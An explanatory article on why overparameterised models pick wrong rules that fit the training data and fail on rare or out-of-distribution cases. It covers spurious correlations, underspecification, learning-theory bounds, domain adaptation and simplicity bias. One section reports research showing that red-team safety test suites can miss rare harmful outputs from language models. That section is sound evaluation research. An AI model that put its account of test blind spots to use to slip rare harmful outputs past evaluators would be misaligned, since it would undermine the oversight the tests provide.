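# Why High-Capacity Models Learn Wrong Rules That Fit the Data, and How This Affects Rare Cases

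## How can many different rules fit the same data?

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by giving it examples instead of instructions. To make a program that tells cows from camels, someone collects photographs, labels each one, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. The result is a function, called a rule or hypothesis, that takes any photograph and returns "cow" or "camel". Nobody writes this rule down, and the labels determine its answers only for the photographs in the collection.

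A model class is the set of all rules that one kind of model can compute. Its capacity measures how many different rules it contains, and so how easily it can fit arbitrary labels. Straight lines form a low-capacity class. Neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, often have more adjustable numbers than they need to match every training label, and researchers call such networks overparameterised. Most training is a form of empirical risk minimisation, a search for the rule with the lowest average penalty on the training examples. Developers hold back other examples as a test set. Both sets normally come from the same source, called the training distribution. A model's average error is the share of cases from that distribution that it gets wrong.

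Two rules can fit every collected example perfectly and still give different outputs on a new input. If the developer wanted one rule and training produces the other, the model passes its tests but fails later, often on an unusual input.

### Counting the rules that fit

Even a small task has a very large number of possible rules. A form with five yes/no questions can be filled in 2^5 = 32 ways. A rule assigns a yes/no decision to each of them, so there are 2^32 possible rules, about 4.3 billion. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses tasks of this type to study neural networks, and gives the general count as 2^(2^n) rules for n questions. For seven questions, the count has 39 digits.

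Each label halves the number of rules that fit. After 20 of the 32 forms are labelled, 12 remain free, so 2^12 = 4,096 rules still fit the data perfectly. For any one of the 12 unseen forms, exactly 2,048 of these rules output yes and 2,048 output no. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the general result. With n cases, k possible answers and m labels, k^(n−m) rules fit, and on every unseen case they divide equally among the k answers. Averaged over all the rules that could be the true one, a learner that has only the 20 labels gets half the unseen forms right, whatever method it uses. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems.

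A test set doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone labels six more forms and draws fitting rules at random until one passes on all six. About one rule in 64 will pass. But 64 rules match all 26 labels, and they again split evenly on each of the six forms still unlabeled.

When several rules fit the data, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it picks. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some rules to others before it sees the data. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers from 0 to 18 and arithmetic that wraps round at 19, like a clock with 19 hours. In their data, 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But the rule f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the same three points and sends 0 to 9.

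Multiplying the extra term in the second rule by any number from 0 to 18 gives a rule that still fits the data. So 19 cubic rules fit, and each gives a different answer at 0. If the class is restricted to straight lines, only f(x) = x fits. But Ebtekar and colleagues build another class of the same size, made up of cubics that all begin x³ − 4x², and the only one that fits sends 0 to 9. A smaller class therefore leaves fewer fitting rules, but whether the right one is among them depends on who picked the class and why.

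The count treats all 4,096 rules as equally likely, but in real tasks they are not, which makes learning easier. Networks generalise largely because training favours some rules, especially simple ones. The theorem means only that this preference must come from something other than the labels.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

When a model learns a wrong rule that fits the data, researchers tend to blame a "spurious correlation". The phrase covers three different situations that need different fixes.

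One kind of wrong rule is a chance pattern in a finite sample. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes how, among many unrelated variables, some will still correlate strongly in a given sample, and the strongest chance correlation grows with the number of variables. For example, a column of yes/no entries filled in by coin flips matches 20 yes/no labels with probability one in 2^20, or about one in a million. A dataset with a million such columns will therefore contain, on average, about one that matches every label by chance. That column will almost certainly fail to match the labels of 20 new examples, so collecting more data removes this kind of spurious rule.

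More data from the training distribution doesn't stop a model from relying on a correlation that holds throughout that distribution but breaks down elsewhere. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. In their example, an outcome equals its cause plus noise with variance 10, and a by-product equals the outcome plus noise with variance 1. Predicting the outcome from the cause alone gives an average squared error of 10. The best combination puts a weight of 1/11 on the cause and 10/11 on the by-product, which reduces the error to about 0.9. More data from the same distribution only makes the estimates of those weights more precise. Arjovsky and colleagues then imagine a disruption that leaves the by-product stuck at one million, which makes the prediction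 jump to around 909,000.

In the remaining situation, the data leave the choice between rules open because the cases that would decide it are missing. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose* (2021) creates this situation deliberately with a "diagonal dataset". In a grid with colours along one side and shapes along the other, the training images come only from the diagonal: red circles, blue squares and green triangles. Colour and shape each predict the label perfectly. More images from the diagonal would not help decide between the two rules, however many were added, but a labelled blue circle would.

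The field's standard example, cows on grass and camels on sand, can illustrate both of the problems that remain with more data. The example began with *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed a commercial image-labelling service's output for photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. The paper contains no classifier of cows and camels, though writers often cite it for one. Its experiments test a classifier on images from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. The classifier's error rose from 19% at locations in the training set to 41% at new ones. The camels come from a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige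 landscapes "camel".

Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the background would both classify every training image correctly. The two rules give different answers for cows on sand and camels on grass, but the training set contains neither, so the data don't determine which rule a model learns.

In a slightly different version of the example, there are as many cows as camels, 90% of each appear against their usual background, and some photographs show the animal only as a distant smudge. For those photographs, shape predicts the label no better than chance, while background is right 90% of the time. The rule with the lowest average error therefore has to use background there, and it will label every smudged cow on a beach "camel". The training set now includes such exceptions, but they don't change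 the rule because background is still right more often than shape. The same data favour shape only where the animal is clear, since relying on background would mislabel one in ten of those photographs.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, whether it arose by coincidence or from a shared cause. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed its use in machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it generalised, whether a person would use it, or whether it did harm. These tests can disagree with the statistical one. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because the moon drives both. Neither causes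 the other, but Bell and Wang point out that one could still predict the other fairly well. Generalisation is the test that matters for errors on unusual inputs, so in this context a cue is spurious if it goes with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere people use the model.

### Rare cases and out-of-distribution cases

A photograph of a cow on sand is a rare case if the source of the training photographs produces, say, one in a thousand. A large enough training or test set from that source will then contain some. If the source never produces one, the photograph is out of distribution, and no test set from that source, however large, can reveal a model's errors on such pictures.

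*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shifts, describes the training distribution as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or groups of people. In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in training, as when a tumour detector is tested on scans from a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training but the proportions change, and models are usually judged by their performance on their worst domain. For example, a filter for abusive comments has to work for comments about every demographic group, including groups that few training comments mention. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction blurs when a domain is very rare in training. If one training photograph in ten million shows a cow on sand, such images count as rare cases but might as well be out of distribution.

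The term "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it whenever the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs between training and test. By that definition, a test set in which half the cows stand on sand is out of distribution even if every photograph in it could have come from the training source. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise this kind of definition. They separate four types of data that people group under the term and warn that progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all. For a single input, the useful question is whether the training source would ever produce it, and how often.

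### Underspecification, the Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

Several research communities have named the surplus of good rules, and their terms overlap without quite matching.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same average error on the training distribution. This is harmful when those models behave differently on other data. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2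 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues got forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D where the fitting procedure started.

The older name for this is the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used it to describe cases where many different equations in a class have about the same minimum error. Choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear prediction means comparing about 140,000 subsets, and typically many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. These subsets lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random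 starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with roughly equal test error. *Why are there many equally good models* (Parikh, 2026) defines the modern formal version, the Rashomon set, as all the models in a class whose loss is within some small tolerance of the lowest achievable.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the narrower term "predictive multiplicity" only for models that are nearly equally accurate but give conflicting predictions on the training data. Its example has 100 people described by two yes/no features, with 25 people for each combination, and the right answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. No straight-line classifier can classify everyone correctly. Four tie for best, each wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of the four disagree about 50 people, and every person's prediction depends on which of the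 four is chosen.

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When there are only two possible answers, one of the models must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two overparameterised models that both fit every training label therefore have no predictive multiplicity on the training set, but they may still disagree about every cow on a beach outside that set.

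Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, distinguish three related terms in roughly this way. The Rashomon effect is nearly a synonym for underspecification but doesn't refer to out-of-distribution inputs. Predictive multiplicity concerns models that conflict inside the training distribution. Underspecification, as they study it, concerns models that agree inside that distribution but disagree outside it. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied the sources of randomness in training one at a time and found that having many good models doesn't determine how much those models disagree.

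D'Amour (2021) concludes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that the surplus of rules that fit the data grew as models became more accurate. Greater accuracy could have shrunk it if imitating nature closely enough forced a model to work the way nature does. But the gains in accuracy came from searching ever larger model classes, which turned out to contain many more ways of scoring well than anyone had pictured.

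### When the best rule on average is the wrong one

The model labels both the smudged cow and the cow missing from the training set "camel", but for different reasons, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish. They call a failure structural when the rule with the lowest average error has to use the spurious cue. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show, so the ink carried extra information. The best possible predictor on that training distribution would therefore use the ink, and a better search for low average error makes the model rely on it more. But nobody has drawn the ink yet in a clinic where the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis.

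An underspecified failure is one where a good rule was available at no cost in average error, and training returned another. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this is often the situation in perception tasks, where the relevant part of the image is usually enough to settle the answer. Here a developer can push training towards the intended rule without necessarily giving up any accuracy on ordinary cases. (Parikh's use of "structural" cuts across this one. It refers to any surplus of good models that persists with unlimited data of the same kind, which would take in the cows that only ever stand on grass.)

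D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural faults from underspecification by comparing models trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. If the fault is structural, all the models should show it. If they fail in different ways, the training procedure is underspecified. A shared failure is weaker evidence of a structural fault than differing failures are of underspecification, because a strong inductive bias could make every model rely on background over shape even when the data favour neither. Ruling that out requires checking whether a model that ignores the background can reach the same average error.

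## What does a low average error guarantee about rare cases?

A perfect fit to 20 of the 32 possible forms guarantees nothing about the other 12. Learning theory can still guarantee a fitted rule a low average error, because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases and most of them resemble cases the learner has already seen. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rare kind of input may well be missing from the training set, but it then seldom appears in the test either, so it hardly affects the average error.

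### How many examples a large class needs

A single rule whose true error is above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 1% and m = 7,400, that bound is about 5 in 10^33.

A learner searches through many rules, and a bad one, with a true error above ε, might fit all m training examples by luck. The chance that at least one bad rule does so is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, the sum of the separate chances if all |H| rules in the class were bad. For 2^100 rules (about 1.3 × 10^30), 7,400 examples and ε = 1%, this bound is about 0.6%. So with more than 99% probability, every rule that fits all 7,400 examples, including whichever one the learner picks, has a true error of at most 1%.

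Because (1 − ε)^m is never more than e^(−εm), the sum stays below a chosen failure probability δ whenever

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (Ngo, 2011) traces this theorem to the paper in which Leslie Valiant founded computational learning theory. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With ε = δ = 1%, a class of 2^100 rules needs about 7,400 examples, and a class a million times larger needs about 8,800. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this logarithm in bits, and in those units the millionfold increase adds only about 20.

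If only average error matters, adding capacity therefore requires relatively few extra examples, but the total is still very large for modern networks. A billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and for a class of that size the formula gives about 1.1 trillion examples.

### Replacing class size with description length

A finer version of the argument charges for the rule the learner ends up with instead of the whole class. Write every rule as a string of bits, in a code where no string is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1, so a rule h of length |h| can have its own share, δ × 2^(−|h|), of the total failure probability. Setting e^(−εm) equal to that share and solving for ε gives each rule its own limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples has

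error ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) credits Blumer and colleagues in the late 1980s with the basic result that finding short rules is enough for learning in this sense. A 100-bit rule still needs 7,400 examples for a 1% error, but a 20-bit rule needs only about 1,800, even if the class also contains infinitely many longer rules. This holds only if the code is fixed before anyone sees the data, because a code written afterwards could give any fitting rule a length of one bit.

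If the model makes some mistakes on the training set, the guarantee is weaker. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the bound for that case:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where P(h) is the weight that the rule received in advance, such as 2^(−|h|). Keeping the gap within one percentage point for a 100-bit rule takes about 370,000 examples. Anyone can compute such a bound for a trained network by compressing the stored model and putting the size of the file into the formula. Wilson uses it to argue that the success of overparameterised networks needs no new theory. A huge class does no harm as long as training prefers rules that compress well.

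*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter descriptions of language models by encoding how a model was trained instead of listing its final parameter values. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model, trained on real data, selects among them. The code records only the selections, which take few bits when the two models make similar predictions. When training text grew in proportion to model size, the resulting bound on loss got tighter as the models grew, up to billions of parameters. This is good evidence that larger models generalise well on average. But the bound applies to the average loss per token (a word or fragment of a word) on text from the training distribution, and rare kinds of text contribute very little to that average.

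### From average error to error on a group

Suppose one photograph in 200 shows a cow on sand, so that this group has probability p = 0.5%. A model that calls every one of these cows "camel" adds only half a percentage point to its average error. It can fail on the whole group, make as many mistakes again elsewhere, and stay within a 1% limit. In general the average error is at least p times the error on the group, so an average error of ε allows a group error as high as

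min(1, ε/p).

To lower that limit to 10% for the cows on sand, the average error has to fall to 0.05%. That is 20 times lower than before and takes 20 times as many photographs, or about 148,000 for the class of 2^100 rules. Around 740 of them would show a cow on sand. The formula also gives 740 for someone who photographs only cows on sand and wants a 10% error on them. So nearly all the extra photographs are needed only because a random sample includes so few cows on sand, and a developer who knows which group to worry about can avoid them by collecting that group deliberately.

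A low average error often doesn't show whether a model is right about rare cases. If inputs come in 1,000 equally rare kinds and the training set has 5,000 examples, any one kind is missing with probability 0.999^5000, or about 0.67%, so on average 6.7 kinds never appear. If seven are missing and the model can learn any combination of "yes" and "no" labels for the kinds, 2^7 = 128 rules fit the data perfectly. One of them is wrong about all seven missing kinds, yet its average error is just 0.7%. To have a 99% chance of seeing every kind, the developer would need about 11,500 examples, or about 138,000 if there were 10,000 equally rare kinds.

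A sample limits how common a missing kind can be. With 5,000 examples, the chance of missing even one kind that has a probability of 0.19% or more is under 5%. This is because at most 526 kinds can be that common, and the sample misses any one of them with a probability of at most about 1 in 13,500. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits of this type, which don't require a list of the kinds in advance.

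The same gap appears in classes that can't label each kind freely. György and colleagues split a string of d bits into two halves, read each half as a whole number, and compare two rules. One answers yes if the left number is greater than the right, and the other also answers yes when they are equal. Both rules are simple and answer yes about half the time. They disagree only on ties, so a single labelled tie is enough to tell them apart, but ties make up only one string in 2^(d/2), or about one in a million when d = 40. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 520,000 random examples of this length, any learner fails to identify at least one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4. A learner that settles on the wrong rule gets every tie wrong, yet its average error is only about one in a million.

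### Testing for rare failures

Test sets can also miss rare failures. A model that fails with probability π passes n independent trials with probability (1 − π)^n. If that probability is below 5%, a tester who sees no failures can rule out a failure rate of π or more with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the equation (1 − π)^n = 0.05 for side effects in small medical trials, where zero events are common. The solution is close to π = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 47,000 trials.

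*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's laboratory, applies the equation to safety tests that count a language model's harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts. Of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed, the largest has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, which is widely cited, has 520.

| True failure rate | Failure-free trials needed to rule it out (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts | Chance of a clean run on 2,100 prompts |
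|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

Such tests are still useful for common failures, and Kaur doesn't conclude otherwise. A run of 520 prompts with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on prompts of that type is below 0.57%. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, 95% of such runs would miss it, so a run with no failures is almost no evidence against it.

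These figures assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The test would then need roughly 100,000 trials instead of 30,000. Showing that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of inputs would take about six million random trials, even if they were independent.

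Testers can learn more from a small sample if they record how close each trial came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* because evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a given harmful output, even when it normally refused. They then took the ten riskiest queries, fitted a line to the way risk rose among them, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. In 86% of their tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on samples of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

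The forecasts depend on an assumption about the shape of the tail, and those for the riskiest query were too low about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

### When the source of the inputs changes

If a new source of inputs keeps the same right answers and makes no input more than r times as likely as it was in training, a model with average error ε on the training source has an average error of at most rε on the new one. The ε/p limit is a special case, because testing only on a group of probability p makes each of its members 1/p times as likely. If the new source includes inputs that the training source never produces, no finite r exists and the limit doesn't apply. Kaur makes the same point about safety tests: passing every test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something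 links the test prompts to the deployment prompts. In Kaur's measurements, prompts from two public test suites were over three times as similar to each other as to ordinary users' queries. The test prompts may still resemble those that real attackers write, but Kaur had no data to check this.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined which assumptions would restore a guarantee. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training source and also unlabelled examples from the new one, such as photographs from beaches that nobody has marked "cow" or "camel". They considered three common assumptions:

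- Every input has the same right answer in both sources. Researchers call this covariate shift.
- The two sources look alike to the model class. For any two rules in the class, the inputs on which they disagree are about as common in one source as in the other.
- Some single rule in the class has a low error on both sources.

The first two conditions are not enough together. Ben-David and colleagues show this with numbered points along a line. The training source produces only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new source produces only even-numbered points. Each rule in the class answers 1 up to some cut-off and 0 beyond it. If the points are packed closely enough, any stretch of the line has nearly the same probability in both sources, and no point has two different labels. But the even points could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner receives no information about which is true.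 For any rule it returns, the error rates on the even points in those two cases add up to 100%, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

A similar construction shows that the first and third assumptions together are not enough. The second and third are enough. Under those two, the error on the new source is at most the sum of the error on the training source, the distance between the sources, and the combined error of the best shared rule. This guarantee does not use the first assumption, covariate shift, which is the one researchers invoke most often.

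The cow example shows that the second assumption, that the two sources are close, is the one that tends to fail. Suppose the new source swaps the backgrounds, so that every cow is on sand and every camel is on grass. The first and third assumptions still hold, because the right labels don't change and the shape rule stays correct. But the shape and background rules, which gave the same label for every training photograph, now give different labels for every new one, so the distance between the sources is as large as it can be.

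One popular remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues built two tasks that give a learner exactly the same kind of data. Reweighting cuts the error on the new inputs from about 100% to almost nothing on one task, but raises it from almost nothing to about 100% on the other.

Stronger assumptions don't necessarily help. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) keeps the covariate shift assumption and adds that a small, known class contains a perfect rule for the new source and that, roughly, no input is more than twice as likely in the new source as in training. The number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. According to the formula in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.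 For inputs made of 100 yes/no features, with ε = δ = 1%, that comes to about 10^15 examples, labelled and unlabelled together.

This is consistent with the rε limit, under which the error could at most double when r = 2. The small class has a perfect rule for the new source but may have no good rule for the training source, so the learner has no easy way to reach a low training-source error in the first place. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) objects that people have read too much into such results, which prove that some adaptation problems are hard but have no bearing on problems that would be easy to learn without the shift. The objection is fair, but it removes the difficulty only for developers who have reason to think their own problem would be easy without the shift.

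### Learners that do better than the guarantee

These limits describe the worst rule that could fit, and a real learner may find a much better one. Ben-David and colleagues remark that adaptation to new sources clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines.

In the example with 1,000 kinds, the unseen kinds cause trouble only because the class can label each kind independently. Suppose instead that the kinds are the 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no features, and that the learner considers only the 20 rules that depend on a single feature, one of which is correct. After 20 random examples, the chance that any wrong rule still fits is less than 1 in 58,000. The correct rule labels all 1,024 kinds correctly, including at least 1,004 that the learner has never seen. A learner with a much larger class would do equally well if it tried these 20 rules first.

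Yang and colleagues compared two small language models whose average-error guarantees differ by little more than a constant factor. The models had the same architecture, and both learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One read the entire written working at every step, and the other read only the part that belonged to the current sub-problem. Each got at least 99.6% of new expressions right when the working was no longer than the training limit of 595 tokens. When the working was 25% to 50% longer than the limit, the model that read everything got only 24.5% right, while the other got 99.3%. Yang and colleagues prove that a model reading everything can also represent the correct rule. They argue that it fails because the full working also allows shorter rules that happen to fit the training data.

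The worst case does occur for some learners. The result about ties leaves open the possibility that a particular learner happens to favour the right rule, but György and colleagues show that ordinary fully connected networks with standard random starting weights do not. Swapping the two halves of every string and exchanging the labels "yes" and "no" turns one rule into the other. Training such a network treats all input positions alike and both labels alike, so the network can't favour either rule, and the number of random examples it needs grows like 2^(d/2). Far fewer examples can be enough if they are carefully chosen. For a learner that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, György and colleagues prove that the rule can be learned exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples, or 82 for 40-bit strings.

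## Which of the fitting rules does training choose?

Ordinary networks have no way to favour the right rule about ties, but on most practical tasks training finds a rule that works on new inputs. This is surprising, because the same networks can fit labels that contain no pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. An image network with 1.6 million weights (its adjustable numbers) still learned all 50,000 labels, but it got 9.8% of the test images right, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it again fitted every training label and got 85.8% of the test images right.

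The random labels took only slightly longer to learn than the true ones. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Capacity alone can't explain why networks generalise, since it was the same whether the labels were true or random. Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, can't explain it alone either. Switching it all off on ImageNet cut test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

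Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to match any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. For 60,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 122,000 weights. So some network of that size labels all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images incorrectly.

A learner that picked uniformly at random from the rules that fit the data would do no better than chance on unseen inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, compared such a learner with trained networks on tasks where each input was a set of answers to seven yes/no questions. With 64 of the 128 possible inputs labelled, about 18 billion billion rules fit the labels. The trained networks did much better than chance on the unseen inputs, provided the correct rule was simple.

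### Simple rules take up more of parameter space

One explanation is that training searches through settings of the weights, and many settings compute the same rule. If some rules correspond to far more settings than others, even a random search will usually find one of those rules.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this without training anything. They randomly set the weights of a small network for seven-question tasks up to ten billion times, and recorded which rule it computed each time. Some rules came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen if all 2^128 possible rules were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a formula in which the r-th most common of N rules has probability 1/(r ln N). This gives the most common rule a probability of about 1.1%.

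If the formula also holds for the rarest rules, probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion samples can confirm only the top of that range. The common rules were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten each rule's list of 128 answers. Valle Pérez and colleagues also cite a general theorem that a rule's probability is at most 2^(−aK+b), where K is roughly its compressed length and a and b are constants for the network. The theorem shows that if a network favours some rules, those rules must be simple, but it doesn't prove that the network favours any.

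Each complex rule is unlikely, but there are many more complex rules than simple ones. About 2^K rules have a compressed length of K bits, so a weak preference for simplicity would still leave most of the probability on complex rules. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025 version) concludes that in ordinary networks the preference for simplicity exactly cancels the growth in the number of rules.

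A rough calculation shows why that is enough. If each rule of K bits has a weight of 2^(−K), the rules of any one length have a total weight of about 1, and a correct rule that needs 20 bits has a weight of 2^(−20). A wrong rule that matches labels only by luck fits all 64 with probability 2^(−64). With 128 possible lengths, the wrong rules that still fit have a combined weight of about 128 × 2^(−64), or 2^(−57). The correct rule's weight is about 137 billion times as much.

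Mingard and colleagues tested whether the preference for simple rules helps networks generalise by varying its strength. In networks built from a certain type of unit, larger random starting weights weaken this preference. When the researchers raised the standard deviation of these weights from 1 to 8, the networks still reached zero training error but generalised much worse on simple tasks. They still produced the simplest rules about 10^25 times as often as the average rule, but this preference was too weak to offset the far greater number of complex rules.

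The same experiments suggest that extra capacity does little harm if the preference is strong. Mingard and colleagues set a limit on complexity, discarded all learned rules above it, and gradually raised it. Once the limit was high enough to admit the correct rule, raising it further steadily increased the error of the learner that draws uniformly, but barely changed that of the network with the strong preference.

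### What gradient descent adds

If the volume of parameter space fully explained which rule training chooses, a network found by guessing parameters at random until they fit the data should generalise as well as a trained one. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the two generalised similarly well. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found a large difference.

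Their training set was 16 handwritten digits, all zeros or sevens. One method repeatedly set a small image network's weights at random and kept only the settings that classified all 16 correctly. The other trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the penalty on a few examples. Each method produced 2,000 networks. The randomly found networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new digits. The trained networks averaged 83.6% with the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3% with standard starting weights. Chiang and colleagues' starting weights were so large that the penalty became tiny as soon as a network fitted the data, so training practically stopped.

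Both explanations are partly right. Random networks that fit 16 examples do far better than the 50% expected from guessing, and gradient descent removes most of the remaining errors. Mingard and colleagues point to an earlier comparison, across many datasets and types of network, in which training and random sampling found each rule with similar probabilities. Peleg and Hein object that this comparison relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. But their own direct test is limited to tiny training sets, because random sampling rarely finds a network that fits many labels. A rule that answers at random matches 16 labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and each extra label doubles the number of tries.

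For linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of features, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero is known to pick the fitting rule with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues explain why. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of some training input, so the weights always remain a sum of such multiples. Only one sum of this kind fits all the labels, and it is the fitting solution with the smallest norm.

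Suppose a photograph of a cow on grass scores 3 for background and 1 for shape, and the model should output 10. Any weights a and b with 3a + b = 10 fit. Gradient descent from zero keeps them in the ratio 3 to 1, so it ends at a = 3 and b = 1. Background gets the larger weight only because its score is larger. A cow on sand, with scores of −3 and 1, then gets an output of −8, so the model labels it "camel". The weights a = 0 and b = 10, which ignore the background, also fit and give the right answer for both cows, but the sum of their squares is 100, compared with 10 for the weights that gradient descent finds.

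A smaller norm does not always mean better generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted the smallest-norm solution to the MNIST handwritten digits and got a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a filter that picks out local patterns, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. Preferring a small norm helps choose among rules built from given features, but it does not show whether those features suit the task.

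### Do larger models prefer simpler rules?

In the classical account, making a model larger first reduces its test error and then increases it, as the model starts to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues found in 2019 that the error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing, which they called "double descent". The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit all the training labels. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, explains this by inductive bias. At the threshold, perhaps only one rule in the class fits, so training has to return it, however strange it is. In a larger class many rules fit, and training can return one that its inductive bias favours. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also attributes the effect to well-chosen inductive biases.

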